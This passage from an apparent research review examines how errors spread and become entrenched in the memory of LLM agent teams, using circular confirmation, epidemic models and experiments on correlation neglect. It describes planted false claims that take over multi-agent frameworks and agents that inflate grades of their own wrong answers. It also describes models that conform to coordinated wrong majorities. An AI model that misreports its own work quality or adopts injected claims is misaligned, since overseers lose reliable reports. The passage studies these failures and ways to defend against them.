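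These figures probably overstate the effect of an ordinary mistake. The debates used only passages that two other models had judged to point clearly to the wrong answer. On two of the three tasks, such passages misled a single agent three to seven times as much as the other passages did. A misread log line might be less convincing than those passages, or more convincing, since nobody would have written it to mislead.

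### How far a planted error travels

In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie and colleagues planted one false claim in each of six widely used frameworks for building teams of agents. Every agent eventually adopted it in five of the frameworks, and 89 per cent did in the sixth, LangChain. The claim spread even in teams that included a reviewer. *Delayed Verification Destabilizes Multi-Agent LLM Belief* (2026) cites the work as showing that one injected error can take over most frameworks.

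The way Xie and colleagues planted the claim explains much of this. They put a plausible but outdated notice about a data source that had moved in the first agent's system instructions, the text that tells an agent what its job is. Agents generally follow those instructions, so a claim there carries more authority than a colleague's note. When the researchers inserted a different false claim as an ordinary message, it reached the final product in almost no runs in most settings. The main exception was the framework MetaGPT on mathematical problems, at 47 per cent. When they presented the claim as company policy or as an urgent security fix, success rates rose to between 77 and 100 per cent in every framework except CrewAI. These figures aren't strictly comparable with the headline result, because one counts agents and the other counts final products. Still, they suggest that an entry like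 m1, which is just a note, would spread much less readily than the headline result implies, unless a later step gave it authority, as E's "confirmed after review" could.

How far an error spreads also depends on where it starts. In LangGraph and CrewAI, with a central agent directing the others, a claim planted in the central agent reached every agent, while a claim planted in a worker reached 10 per cent of agents in LangGraph and 16 per cent in CrewAI. A shared store is more like the central agent than like a worker, because every agent reads it.

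Xie and colleagues describe the spread with a model from the study of epidemics. Let s_i(t) be the probability that agent i holds the false claim at round t, β the probability that one message from an agent that holds it convinces a reader, and δ the probability that an agent drops the claim. Then:

s_i(t + 1) = (1 − δ) s_i(t) + (1 − s_i(t)) × [1 − ∏ (1 − β s_j(t))]

The product runs over every agent j whose messages i reads. The expression in square brackets is the probability that at least one of these messages succeeds. The researchers fitted a β of 0.37 for a group in which everyone reads everyone. At that value, one agent that certainly holds the claim convinces a reader with probability 0.37, and three such agents together do so with probability 0.75.

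The model thus treats three agents that repeat one error as three separate chances to be convinced, which is the same mistake as counting m1, m2 and m3 as three reports. It would predict the same spread if the three agents had each made the error independently. The fitted value also comes from tracking a meaningless codeword through the conversation, so it measures how readily agents repeat text, not how readily they believe it. Experiments on conformity can test whether readers give extra weight to repetition.

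Xie and colleagues derive from the equation that a small error can grow only if βρ is greater than δ. The spectral radius, ρ, measures how strongly the pattern of who reads whom feeds back on itself. For n agents that all read one another, ρ is n − 1. In a one-way chain, where no agent reads from those downstream of it, ρ is zero and the condition can't hold. But in MetaGPT, one of the two chain frameworks, the claim reached every agent. An error can travel the length of a chain without feedback, so a system that doesn't meet the condition isn't necessarily safe, and the researchers call the condition a heuristic.

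If a chain of five agents starts using a common store, the first can read what the last wrote, and ρ can rise from zero to four. Shen, Liu and colleagues report in *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that teams usually do best with moderately sparse links, which hold back errors but still let useful findings through. A store that every agent reads and writes removes that sparseness, whatever the team's official structure.

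### Reports from practice

There is much less evidence from systems in everyday use. In *All My Agents Became the Same Person* (2026), a team running several agents on different research areas reports finding one morning that all the agents had reached the same conclusion. The team traced it to one agent, whose view had spread through a shared memory, a bulletin board and a feature that let agents read each other's current conclusions before starting work. They blamed this feature most and removed it. They also limited each agent by default to the memory for its own area, labelled anything that came from elsewhere, and deleted dozens of entries that would have spread the view again.

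The account fits the loop closely, but it is an anecdote, with no logs, counts or comparison with agents working separately. The agents might also have converged partly because they used the same model or similar prompts, and the team did not report rerunning any of them without the store to check.

Qi and colleagues collected 120 candidate memories from 79 recorded runs and reports of their own project, and people judged which ones should be stored. Some candidates were supported by copied sources, and others by agents that shared a prompt or a tool. The conditions for circular confirmation therefore do occur in recorded work, but we can't tell from one project how common they are elsewhere or how often they cause harm.

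The shortage of documented cases is weak evidence that the problem is rare. The team whose agents converged noticed the problem only because all the agents agreed. The team writes that if three agents out of five had drifted, it might have mistaken this for genuine agreement and acted on it.

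## How does an agent come to confirm its own earlier notes?

An agent working alone can also confirm its own notes, because it both writes and reads its store over many sessions. Liao and colleagues give the example of an agent that calls an outside service, API X, and gets several timeouts. API X may have failed permanently, or it may be refusing calls for a few minutes because it has received too many. The agent stores "API X failed" and avoids the service in later sessions. The example is not experimental evidence, but it helps distinguish three ways a note can seem better supported than it is.

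In re-reading, the agent finds its own note in a later session and counts it as a second finding, as Agent A did with m1 in the earlier case.

In re-derivation, the agent reasons through the question again while reading its earlier note. It might open the old error log, which is as consistent with a temporary refusal as with a permanent failure, and conclude again that API X has failed. The conclusion looks like new evidence because the agent did new work to reach it.

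In selective observation, acting on a note keeps the agent from seeing evidence against it. For example, an agent with a note that API X is not working sends its request to another service and completes the task, so it never makes the call that would show API X working again.

Recording who wrote the note would be enough to expose re-reading. To avoid re-derivation, the agent would have to read the log before reading the note. Neither precaution helps with selective observation, because there may be no evidence against the note until someone calls API X.

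### An agent that grades its own work

Many agents store each finished task with a score and later use the high-scoring tasks as examples. Outside a benchmark there is usually no answer key, so a language model assigns the score, often the same model that did the task. In *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026) had three models answer factual questions and grade their own answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 31 per cent of its wrong answers as correct, compared with 54 per cent for GPT-5.4-mini and 41 per cent for the larger GPT-5.4. The researchers did not check all the answers in the same way, so these figures can't be used to rank the models.

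An inflated score can do harm in two ways. If the store is more likely to return high-scoring entries, it returns overrated mistakes more often. Suppose it picks entries with probability proportional to e^(Q/T), where Q is the score and a larger T makes the score matter less. Raising the scores of wrong entries by b then multiplies their share of retrievals by up to e^(b/T), which is 7.4 for b = 1 and T = 0.5. If the store ranks entries only by similarity but shows the agent their scores, it doesn't return the mistakes more often, but the agent may rely on them more.

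Asadolahi and colleagues tested the second route on BIRD, a benchmark of 1,534 questions that an agent answers by writing database queries. For each question, the agent retrieved the four most similar past questions, with its old queries and grades. It then wrote a new query, graded it and stored the result.

The researchers describe what should happen with a simple model. Let p be the share of trusted entries that are wrong, and let the agent's error rate be e = e₀ + κp, where e₀ is its error rate with a clean store and κ measures how much wrong entries mislead it. The agent approves a wrong answer with probability ℓ and a right one with probability s. The share of wrong answers among newly trusted entries is then:

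q(p) = eℓ / [eℓ + (1 − e)s]

On BIRD, the researchers measured e₀ = 0.32, κ = 0.38, ℓ = 0.76 and s = 0.90. With these values and a clean store, 28 per cent of the entries the agent newly trusts would be wrong. Once 28 per cent of the whole store is wrong, the agent makes more mistakes, and the share of wrong entries among those it newly trusts rises to 39 per cent, then 43, and settles at 45. The observed share was 42 per cent, much closer to 45 than to 28.

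κ is the weak point because it comes from a correlation. The agent made more errors on questions for which it had retrieved more wrong entries, but similar questions are often hard for the same reason, so it might have got them wrong whatever it retrieved. The correlation held among both easy and hard questions, but the difficulty rating was too coarse to rule this explanation out.

Better evidence comes from changing the scores. In a second version of the agent, a program checked each stored query for three signs of trouble: it crashed, timed out or gave different results when rerun; it returned nothing for a question that should have an answer; or it searched for a name that was not in the question, which suggests that the agent had copied the name from an old entry. Ninety per cent of the entries the program flagged were wrong. The program only set their scores to zero, and this raised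 accuracy by 1.9 percentage points with the questions in one order and 3.9 in another.

Giving the grader outside evidence helped much more than using a stronger grader. On Haiku's factual answers, the correlation between stored score and truth was 0.22. It rose to 0.32 when GPT-5.4 regraded the answers, to 0.27 with the average grade of three GPT-5.4 models, and to 0.81 with a grader that looked up outside evidence.

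Asadolahi and colleagues attribute this to shared errors. GPT-5.4's grading errors had a correlation of 0.31 with Haiku's, compared with 0.05 for the grader that looked things up. But these correlations don't control for whether each answer was actually correct. If half the answers in a store were right, two graders that judged them by coin toss would have a correlation of 0.5 on this measure, because their errors would be measured against the same correct answers. The lookup grader may have done better largely because it was right more often.

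An agent's answers can be graded by a check that fails in different ways from the agent's own reasoning, such as a database query. This prevents self-confirmation through re-derivation, because the grade doesn't come from repeating the reasoning behind the answer. It also makes re-reading less harmful, because the grade adds some independent evidence. It does little about selective observation, because the database returns results only for queries the agent chose to write.

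### When the agent answers the same question again

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, studied re-derivation in a store where nothing is deleted. An agent answers a question using a few randomly drawn entries, adds its answer to the store, and repeats this 150 times. In the main experiment, 90% of the starting entries were false. Of 220 runs across five models, 173 ended with false entries dominating the store, which the researchers call capture. In another 39, false entries fell to a much smaller share of the store, and the remaining eight ended in between. The first 15 runs had split seven to eight between the two main outcomes, so a test that small would have made the risk of capture look much lower.

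When agents copy entries at random, as in the urn described earlier, their stores can end up with any mixture of true and false entries. The models' stores instead went to one extreme or the other, because the more false entries the models retrieved, the more likely they were to write the false claim.

Suppose a small share f of the entries in memory is false and the agent reads k entries. The chance that it sees a false one is about kf. If seeing one leads it to write the false claim with probability γ, then a share of about kfγ of its new entries will be false. The false share therefore grows if γ is above 1/k and shrinks if γ is below it. Chen and colleagues used this threshold to predict which way a memory store would drift, and were right in 353 of 360 runs on 36 real facts.

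Models also copy false entries more often when they know less about the fact in question. When every retrieved entry was false, models copied the false claim 71 per cent of the time for the facts they knew least well and 41 per cent for those they knew best. Training can't have taught a model whether API X is working today, so the rate for false notes about an agent's own surroundings is probably closer to 71 per cent.

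The researchers also tried several remedies. Adding a fixed number of verified entries reduced the rate of capture from 47 per cent to between 20 and 40 per cent, depending on when they added them, because the first few steps largely determined a run's outcome. A consistency check on new entries backfired, leaving stores 99 per cent false, because it favoured whichever claim already had the majority. Labelling entries by origin changed nothing unless the labels were correlated with the truth. A label such as "my own note" might therefore let an auditor spot re-reading without changing what the agent does.

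All these figures depend on entries being retrieved at random. When Chen and colleagues ranked entries by similarity instead, the rate of capture changed by 50 percentage points. The experiments therefore show that a self-written store may or may not be captured, but not how often capture happens in ordinary stores.

Some agents keep one running summary instead of separate entries. At each turn, the agent rewrites it from the previous summary, its last action and the latest observation. *KEEPER* describes how a summary that wrongly records a necessary step as complete can stay wrong. Later observations may not mention that step, so each rewrite repeats the mistake.

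The researchers followed individual claims through one run and found that wrong claims survived even after observations that should have corrected them. One run shows that this can happen, but not how often. The researchers also compared four additional training signals and found that teaching the model to predict rewards gave the best task scores, but this doesn't show that fewer wrong claims survived. A low number of surviving errors wouldn't be enough to show that a summary is good either, since a summary that drops everything also drops its errors.

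### Deleting a rule may not delete its error

Wang and colleagues distinguish two ways a faulty rule can persist. In propagation, the agent retrieves the rule and follows it. In reproduction, following the rule shapes the agent's record of its work, and the agent then draws a new faulty rule from that record.

Suppose an agent records a rule to use API Y because API X has failed. The agent follows the rule, so every later record shows it completing its task with API Y, and none shows it trying API X. When the agent reviews those records for lessons, it may write "API Y is the reliable choice". Deleting the original rule now leaves both the new rule and the records, from which the agent could derive a similar rule again.

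The direct evidence that harmful rules lead to more harmful rules is weak. Wang and colleagues flagged a rule as harmful if tasks that retrieved it succeeded at least 5 percentage points less often than tasks that didn't. In most of the six settings they examined, rules drawn from tasks that retrieved a flagged rule were more likely to be flagged, by as much as 55 percentage points. But difficult tasks may retrieve the same kinds of rules, and the researchers do not claim to have shown causation.

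Tests of a system called Anti-Persistence give better evidence that storing rules can do harm. The system keeps records of tasks and outcomes, writes guidance for the current task when that seems useful, and then discards the guidance. Its developers compared it with a version that stored the guidance for reuse. With Llama-4-Scout on simulated household tasks, the agent succeeded 54.7 per cent of the time when it discarded the guidance and 26.7 per cent when it kept it. Discarding also did better in the other three comparisons, by 3 to 12 points. The comparison doesn't show whether propagation or reproduction caused the harm.

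An agent that discards its earlier guidance can't re-read it. But it can still derive the same guidance again, because it works from records that the guidance shaped. Its observations can also still be selective, because those records contain only what it tried.

### The call the agent never makes

For the API X case, Liao and colleagues propose storing several possible conclusions, each with a probability. "API X has failed for good" and "API X is limiting calls" would both stay in memory. When an observation supports a conclusion, its probability p rises to 1 − (1 − p)(1 − Δ), up to a maximum of 0.99, where Δ is the strength of the support. When an observation supports a rival conclusion, p drops to 0.25.

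If the agent starts with a 0.7 probability that the failure is permanent, and each further timeout has a strength of 0.5, three more timeouts raise the probability to 0.85, 0.93 and 0.96. One successful call then lowers it to 0.25, so the agent can change its mind quickly if it makes that call. But the formula treats every timeout as independent, even if they all came from the same busy minute. If the agent fed its own note back in as an observation, the probability would rise again. Using probabilities doesn't stop the agent from confirming its own notes by re-reading them, and could even make the result look more precise.

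Keeping alternative conclusions in memory helps with re-derivation, because the agent sees them when it reasons again. On simulated household tasks, an agent whose memory kept the alternatives and their probabilities succeeded 59.9 per cent of the time. Success fell to 28.7 per cent when the memory kept only the likeliest conclusion, and to 51.8 per cent when it kept the alternatives but hid their probabilities. Most of the benefit on these tasks came from seeing that there was an alternative. The probabilities mattered more for questions about long conversations.

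No one has yet tested whether this breaks selective observation. The researchers took the household memory from expert runs collected in advance, so the agent could not confirm a belief by avoiding something. In another test, Liao and colleagues took 102 badly wrong entries and updated each one ten times with a mixture of accurate and misleading observations. The correct conclusion overtook the wrong one nearly twice as often as in a memory that kept single conclusions. But the researchers supplied those observations, and an agent that avoids API X would receive none about it.

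A probability gives the agent a reason to retry only if the agent also weighs the benefit of success against the harm of failure. If API X has a 10 per cent chance of working, one more call is worthwhile when the benefit is more than nine times the harm. The agent should count the benefit to later sessions, since one success would correct the note for all of them, but an agent concerned only with its current task would leave that out.

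A simpler rule is to retry now and then regardless of the note. An agent that tries API X in one session out of 20 would take, on average, 20 sessions to discover that it was working again. The system built by Wang and colleagues does something similar when deciding how to use its records. After a warm-up period, it picks a method at random one time in ten, so a few early failures can't rule a method out permanently.

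### Several attempts before one lesson

An agent can make a mistake and then store a lesson that endorses it, which Zhu, Qi and colleagues (2026) call the self-confirmation trap in *Beyond Self-Reflection*. In their example, an airline's rules forbid paying for a booking change with a travel certificate. When the system rejects the payment, the agent decides that it did the steps in the wrong order and stores advice to reorder them and try the certificate again. To avoid the trap, Zhu, Qi and colleagues have the agent run a task several times before storing a lesson from it, which gives the agent more to compare.

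In one procedure, two different models each attempt a task twice without seeing the other attempts. A third model compares the four attempts and drafts lessons. The first two models then vote separately on each lesson, and only lessons approved by both enter memory.

Zhu and colleagues had human annotators examine lessons from retail tasks on which at least one attempt had failed. Of the lessons an agent drew from its own single attempt, 22 per cent endorsed a mistake. The figure was 11 per cent when one model compared four of its own attempts, and 5 per cent under the full procedure. The researchers don't give the number of lessons, so the precision of these percentages is hard to judge.

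The two reviewers' mistakes overlapped surprisingly little. One missed 40 per cent of the faulty lessons and the other missed 32 per cent. Both missed the same 12 per cent, close to the 13 per cent expected if their misses were independent. Their mistakes overlapped less than those of the graders of Haiku's answers, perhaps because the reviewers could compare four attempts and see how the tools had responded. However, requiring both reviewers to approve a lesson also rejected 18 per cent of the correct ones.

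The researchers also tested what a bad lesson does to later work. They chose new retail tasks for which the store returned a lesson known to be wrong, and ran them 60 times under each of three conditions:

| What happened to the bad lesson | Runs that repeated its error | Runs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | 50% | 40% |
| Removed | 30% | 55% |
| Corrected | 20% | 65% |

The agent still made the same mistake in three out of ten runs with the lesson removed. Memory therefore caused some of the repeated errors, but the model would have made many of them anyway. Those errors would remain after a bad note was deleted, though a good note can sometimes prevent them.

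Fresh attempts prevent re-derivation if each one starts from the task rather than from an earlier conclusion. Here they prevent it only partly, because the models can consult lessons from previous tasks while they work. Comparing attempts also reduces selective observation, since one model may try what another avoided. But the reviewers never rerun the task to test a proposed lesson. If all four attempts had avoided API X, the reviewers would have had no successful call to cite against the claim that it had failed.

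### Self-written memory can still help

Three of these studies compared agents without memory to agents that used their own notes. The table gives success rates, which are comparable only within a row.

| Tasks | No memory | Own notes, stored unchecked | With a remedy | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database queries | 52.4% | 54.0% | 56.9% | A program lowers the scores of suspect entries |
| Customer service, on new tasks | 76.4% | 76.5% | 85.1% | Models compare four attempts and review the lessons |
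| Household, shopping and science simulations | 40.6% | 49.0% | 59.9% | The agent discards its guidance after each task |

Even unchecked notes did no harm on average, although they barely improved results in customer service. The remedies helped more, partly for reasons other than preventing self-confirmation. For instance, four attempts at a task produce more information than one, and a single model that compared four of its own attempts reached 81.1 per cent in customer service.

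Some failures also don't show up in the averages. For Llama-4-Scout on the science tasks, Wang and colleagues found that storing both records and rules reduced success from 9.4 to 7.2 per cent.

The net effect of notes depends on how much good ones help and how much bad ones hurt. Wang and colleagues tested an agent on 30 tasks with either correct or deliberately faulty instructions. It succeeded 23 per cent of the time with no instructions, 40 per cent with correct ones and 20 per cent with faulty ones, so the faulty instructions lost it only about one task. In the retail cases that Zhu and colleagues selected, however, a bad lesson caused a 15-point drop. An agent can easily ignore some bad advice, but advice may do more damage if it resembles a mistake the agent was already likely to make.

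Screening notes does not always help either. When GPT-5.5 checked each new rule before storage, an agent that relied on stored rules improved its success on the shopping tasks from 38.7 to 46.0 per cent. But adding the screened rules to Anti-Persistence reduced its success from 56.0 to 44.0 per cent. An agent that can write guidance for its current task may do better without rules it wrote for other tasks, even when another model has approved them. Records of past attempts and their outcomes were more consistently useful. Agents that stored these records without drawing rules from them succeeded 53.5 per cent of the time across the nine combinations of model and task.

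## Do readers notice that agreeing reports share a source?

The false majority in the timeout example would do no harm if the fifth agent noticed that m1, m2 and m3 all came from log L and gave them the weight of one report. To test whether readers do this, an experimenter has to hold the number of agreeing reports fixed and change only their sources. Moving towards a majority is conforming, which makes sense if the reports are independent, but a reader that moves just as far when it knows they share a source is neglecting dependence. An experimenter who varies only the size of the majority can't distinguish conforming from neglecting dependence.

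### Four articles and one expert

*The Illusion of Consensus* (Yousif, Aboody and Keil, 2019) tested whether people notice when agreeing reports share a source. In the study, 240 participants read invented news articles about whether Japan's economy would keep improving, then rated their agreement that it would from 0 to 100. One group read four articles that said yes, each citing a different expert, and one that said no. A second group also read four that said yes and one that said no, but the four all cited the same expert. A third group read one article on each side. The second and third groups had both heard from one expert on each side, so readers who counted experts would have given similar ratings in both groups.

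Readers didn't notice the shared source. Four favourable articles raised agreement 15 points above the third group's when they cited four experts, and 13 points above it when they all cited the same one. Yousif and colleagues then ran four more experiments, each with 240 new people.

| Experiment | Points gained, four sources | Points gained, one source |
|---|---|---|
| News articles on Japan's economy | 15 | 13 |
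| Student essays on a Swedish tax | 12 | 11 |
| Economy articles, readers recall the sources before rating | 14 | 11 |
| Economy articles, only readers who had said separate sources are more believable | 20 | 14 |
| News articles about a bear at a school | 23 | 4 |

Readers generally noticed which experts the articles cited, but they made little use of knowing that the source was shared. The result of the first experiment held even among readers who identified every expert correctly.

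However, the experiments do not show that people ignore shared sources completely. The 2-point gap in the first experiment has a margin of error of about 6 points. In the third, one expert persuaded people less than four experts did once the researchers left out the highest and lowest fifths of the ratings. The 6-point gap in the fourth came from only about 40 readers per group, too few to tell whether it was real.

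In the bear experiment, people discounted the repeated source almost fully. Four articles quoting one student clearly add nothing to what that student saw. This is less clear with an economist, because four journalists might have chosen the same one for being good. Their choice would then be some evidence, as Coady's argument about followers allows. Ratings of an economy's prospects also have no correct value, so we can't say how much of the 13 points was a mistake.

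### A task with a right answer

*Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (Enke and Zimmermann, 2019) avoided both problems by having computers pass on the information. Participants estimated how many items an imaginary container held and earned more for accurate answers. Four computers, A to D, each produced an unbiased estimate. One group saw all four estimates. The other saw A's estimate and three averages: A with B, A with C, and A with D. The second group could use A's estimate to work out B's, C's and D's from the averages, so both groups had the same information.

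In one task, computer A's estimate was 12 and the other computers' estimates were 9, 10 and 0, for an average of 7.75. The second group saw A's 12 and its average with each of the other estimates, which came to 10.5, 11 and 6. Doubling 10.5 and subtracting 12 recovers B's estimate of 9. Simply averaging the four visible numbers gives 9.88, because A's estimate then has five-eighths of the weight instead of a quarter. The median answer was 8 in the first group and 9.1 in the second. The true number was 10, so double counting happened to help in this task, but over the whole experiment it cost participants about €2.70, nearly half of what they typically earned for accuracy.

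Enke and Zimmermann measure neglect with a number χ, which is 0 for someone who corrects fully for the overlap and 1 for someone who takes the plain average:

belief = correct average + (3/8) × χ × (A's estimate − average of the other three)

The median χ was 0.68 with overlapping numbers and 0.05 with separate ones. Most people corrected either almost fully or hardly at all. Tripling the pay made little difference.

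Participants seem to have had more trouble recognising that the overlap mattered than correcting for it. When the researchers used only two computers and one average, the median χ fell to 0.00. When they kept two computers but showed three messages from intermediaries, which required the same calculation, the median was 0.25. People who worked on both versions of the original task, one with separate numbers and one with overlapping numbers, mostly answered correctly.

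Later studies found that people discount shared sources more in some conditions than in others. Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus*, showed people one mock social media post for genetically modified crops and one against, followed by nine more in favour. For half the participants, every favourable post cited a new expert, while for the rest, different news outlets cited the same expert in different words. Confidence rose in both groups over the first three extra posts, but then kept rising only in the group that saw new experts. A second experiment with posts against the crops gave a similar pattern.

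These readers gave early repetitions too much weight but did not keep adding weight indefinitely. The researchers had excluded participants who misremembered how many experts they had seen, so the results apply mainly to people who had noticed the repetition. People also differ a lot. In *How Convincing Is a Crowd?*, 78 US adults each judged 60 real claims, and almost all of them moved towards the consensus. According to Connor Desai and colleagues, only 23 per cent consistently gave more weight to independent agreement. They also report that participants in earlier experiments often said a much-cited expert seemed more credible because so many people cited them. Those participants, at least, became more confident because they judged the expert more credible, not because they failed to notice the repetition.

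DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel modelled in 2003 a group of people who neglect shared sources and keep talking to one another. Everyone starts with an estimate. In each round, they average their current view with the views of the people they listen to, treating everything they hear as new information. The economists call this failure to allow for repetition persuasion bias. The group eventually agrees, but the weight of each starting estimate depends on how widely it was heard as well as on its accuracy. Suppose A listens to ten colleagues, who each listen only to A and themselves. If all eleven starting estimates are equally accurate, each should have one-eleventh of the weight. In the model, A's has 11/31, or about 35 per cent. An agent whose notes everyone retrieves would have much the same disproportionate influence.

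### Language models among agents that are wrong

Most tests of language models in groups measure conformity. *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively* (Xu, An and colleagues, 2026) presents ManBench, a set of 4,838 multiple-choice questions. A model first answers alone, then answers again after other agents have argued for the same plausible wrong answer. In some groups, the agents play roles, such as an expert who endorses the claim or a doubter who comes to accept it. To test memory, the researchers also reduced the conversation to a short summary of beliefs and asked the model again with only that summary.

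All 13 models made more mistakes after reading either kind of conversation. The table gives error rates for five of them.

| Model | Alone | Group without roles | Group without roles, summary only | Group with roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 17.6% | 36.0% | 13.6% | 41.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 20.5% | 28.7% | 24.1% | 45.9% |
| GPT-4o | 26.0% | 56.0% | 48.1% | 64.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 25.5% | 68.9% | 57.5% | 74.8% |
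| Llama3.1-8B | 44.6% | 70.3% | 88.0% | 99.7% |

For groups without roles, 12 of the 13 models lost fewer correct answers after reading the summary than after reading the conversation, while Llama3.1-8B lost more. Xu and colleagues attribute the improvement to memory decay, but the summary also removes most of the arguments and the repeated agreement, so we can't tell which of these mattered.

Their figures for summaries of groups with roles are harder to use because they are inconsistent. They report that GPT-5 lost 1.7 per cent of its correct answers in this condition, which would put its error rate at 19 per cent at most, but they also report an error rate of 39 per cent. The figures for several other models have similar discrepancies, so the results without roles are a better guide to what persists in memory.

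Larger groups were more persuasive up to a point. With one other agent and no roles, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku gave up about 37 per cent of their correct answers. With seven, they gave up about 56 per cent, and adding more agents made little difference. Most of the effect therefore came from hearing the wrong answer once. When the agents had roles, groups of six were the most persuasive, and with nine or more the models did slightly better than they had alone. Xu and colleagues suggest that a large, coordinated group looks suspicious. But the mix of roles also changed with group size, so the number of agents may not be the cause.

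The researchers then tried instructions meant to help models resist. One, called source scrutiny, tells a model to look for persuasive intent and treat unnaturally coherent agreement as a sign of manipulation. When GPT-4o faced groups without roles, this reduced the share of correct answers it abandoned from 46.0 to 26.5 per cent. Telling the model to start from its own knowledge reduced it further, to 17.8 per cent. Source scrutiny doesn't tell the model to check whether the agents got their claim from the same place, so it could help against a staged conspiracy but might do little against honest notes such as m2 and m3.

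Training had a larger effect, but it could also make a model too resistant to other agents' answers. After training only on examples of resisting false claims, Llama3.1-8B abandoned 18.2 per cent of its correct answers when groups with roles gave false ones, down from 99.5 per cent. But it also abandoned its correct answer 38.5 per cent of the time when the other agents agreed with it. Adding examples in which the group was right cut this second rate to 1.1 per cent and raised the first only to 21.5 per cent. A reader that distrusts all agreement would also lose the benefit of independent evidence.

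ManBench does not compare agents that share a source with agents that found their answers separately. A model might follow seven agents because it assumes that each has some knowledge of the answer. Other evidence suggests that models consider how reliable a source is. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), models followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better record of accuracy, even though the claim was the same. A model that follows other agents can therefore be responding to apparent evidence, even when that evidence is bad.

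De Marzo and colleagues (2026, *Science Advances*) measured what they call majority force, the strength with which an agent's choice follows the majority of its group. The agents chose between options with no right answer, so their agreement was not evidence that a choice was correct. The result helps explain how agents reach a common choice, but it can't show whether they overvalue shared evidence.

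Hu and colleagues tested a situation closer to a shared store. Five analysts running on the same model read the same feed and judged a claim that the feed did not establish. Across the groups of models tested, a majority of the analysts accepted 59.6 to 75.0 per cent of such claims, so agreement among readers of one feed is a poor safeguard. A separate judge, which could read the feed and the analysts' reports, accepted 57.7 to 69.5 per cent. The study had no matching condition with separate feeds, so we don't know whether the judge gave the analysts' agreement too much weight or misread the feed as they did.

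### The same reports from different sources

In two recent studies, researchers told models where reports came from and varied whether the reports depended on each other. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) gave 13 models 500 scenarios in which sources disagree. Some speakers are original observers, and others only relay an observer's record. In one comparison, two speakers have either the same original record or separate ones. Another part of the benchmark varies independence along with the sources' past accuracy and the quality of their current evidence. The researchers measured how much a model's choice between two claims changed when the evidence became independent.

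The change was 70.2 percentage points for GPT-5.4, 55.0 for Claude Opus 4.7, 18.3 for Grok 4.3 and 0.7 for GPT-6 Sol. Models therefore differ widely in how much they respond when the prompt describes a shared origin, and newer models are not always more sensitive.

A small effect doesn't necessarily mean that a model would count copies as separate evidence. When Zhang and colleagues swapped the past records of two conflicting sources, GPT-6 Sol always switched to the source with the better record. If past accuracy also determined its choices in the other scenarios, independence could not have changed them much. The disputed scenarios also have no correct answer, so a change of 70 points might be too large.

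Models, like the people in Yousif and colleagues' experiments, can identify a relevant fact without using it. Qwen3.8-27B identified the source with the better record 99.5 per cent of the time, but swapping the records didn't change its choices at all. In Kawada and Kellis's *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026), models that had correctly rejected a proposed answer to a logic problem when asked to check it still adopted that answer 93 to 100 per cent of the time when it came up during the task. Asking an agent whether m1 and m2 share a source may therefore be a poor test of whether it will count them as one piece of evidence.

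Kawada and Kellis also found that models are more easily persuaded by errors they were already likely to make. This gives some support to the earlier suggestion that A's misreading will seem plausible to B if both run on the same model.

Testing whether a model gives the right weight to reports that share a source requires problems in which that weight can be calculated. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (*Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, 2026) built 2,976 such problems. Each contains six reports about a yes-or-no question, three from each of two sources, and every report has a 0.65 chance of being right. The researchers varied δ, the correlation between the correctness of two reports from the same source, and stated the relevant figures in the prompt.

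The next table shows how much evidence three agreeing reports from one source provide. The last column starts from even odds and leaves out the other source.

| δ | Equivalent number of independent reports | Probability that the reports are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 0.86 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 0.74 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.65 |

Reports with the same source label can still be independent, as in the first row. Counting each source once is exactly right only in the last row, and it discards some of the evidence in the others.

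Shao and colleagues asked four models for a probability, with and without an instruction to count only the first report from each source. They measured the error of each answer as its squared distance from the correct probability. When δ was 0, meaning that reports with the same source label did not share errors, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction in all 744 problems, and this raised their average error by 0.044. Following the instruction exactly produces an average error of 0.044 on these problems, so without it the two models must have been almost exactly right and had not assumed that reports with the same label shared errors.

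The instruction also made Claude Haiku 5.5 worse by 0.0295 when δ was 0, but improved it by 0.0302 when δ was 1 and the three reports were effectively copies. For an improvement that large, Haiku's original answers to the δ = 1 problems must typically have been off by at least 17 percentage points. Double counting would produce such errors, although the score doesn't measure their direction. GPT-6 Luna followed the instruction in only 165 of the 744 problems with δ at 0, yet its answers improved slightly. Checking whether a model follows the instruction therefore doesn't establish whether its answers improve.

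Telling models about sources can make them discount documents that aren't copies, even without a rule for counting sources. In *Copies or Sources?*, an experiment cited by Shao and colleagues, statements about sources reduced the influence of such documents by 0.04 to 0.12 in log-odds. A reduction of 0.12 would lower odds of 3 to 1 to about 2.7 to 1. Repetition can also outweigh a source's credibility. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) describes a study in which models preferred institutional sources until the prompt repeated information from a less credible one.

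The models in the studies by Zhang and Shao were given more information than most readers of a shared store get. Their prompts described where the reports came from, and Shao's also gave the strength of the dependence. The wording of m1, m2 and m3 reveals neither.

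## How can a memory record where support came from?

A store can record the origins of its claims in a provenance graph. The nodes are entries and sources, and each arrow runs from a node to an entry derived from it. In the timeout example, arrows run from log L to m1, from m1 to m2, from m1 and m2 to m3, and from test T to m4. A node with no incoming arrow is a root. To find the sources behind an entry, software follows the arrows backwards to the roots.

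*Remembering Through Change* (2026) proves that, in one design, a reader can trace any entry to all its sources, with each shared source listed once. The proof assumes that every entry cites valid facts and that an archive keeps the original observations. It doesn't depend on whether the entries are true.

An arrow shows what material a writer worked from, but not whether that material supports the claim. The arrow from L to m1 is correct even though A misread the log. *PGMem* (2026) therefore keeps two kinds of link. Source edges connect an entry to the material it was built from, and evidence edges record whether one entry supports, contradicts, replaces or is irrelevant to another. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) similarly separates the sources an agent cites from those that a check has found to support its claim.

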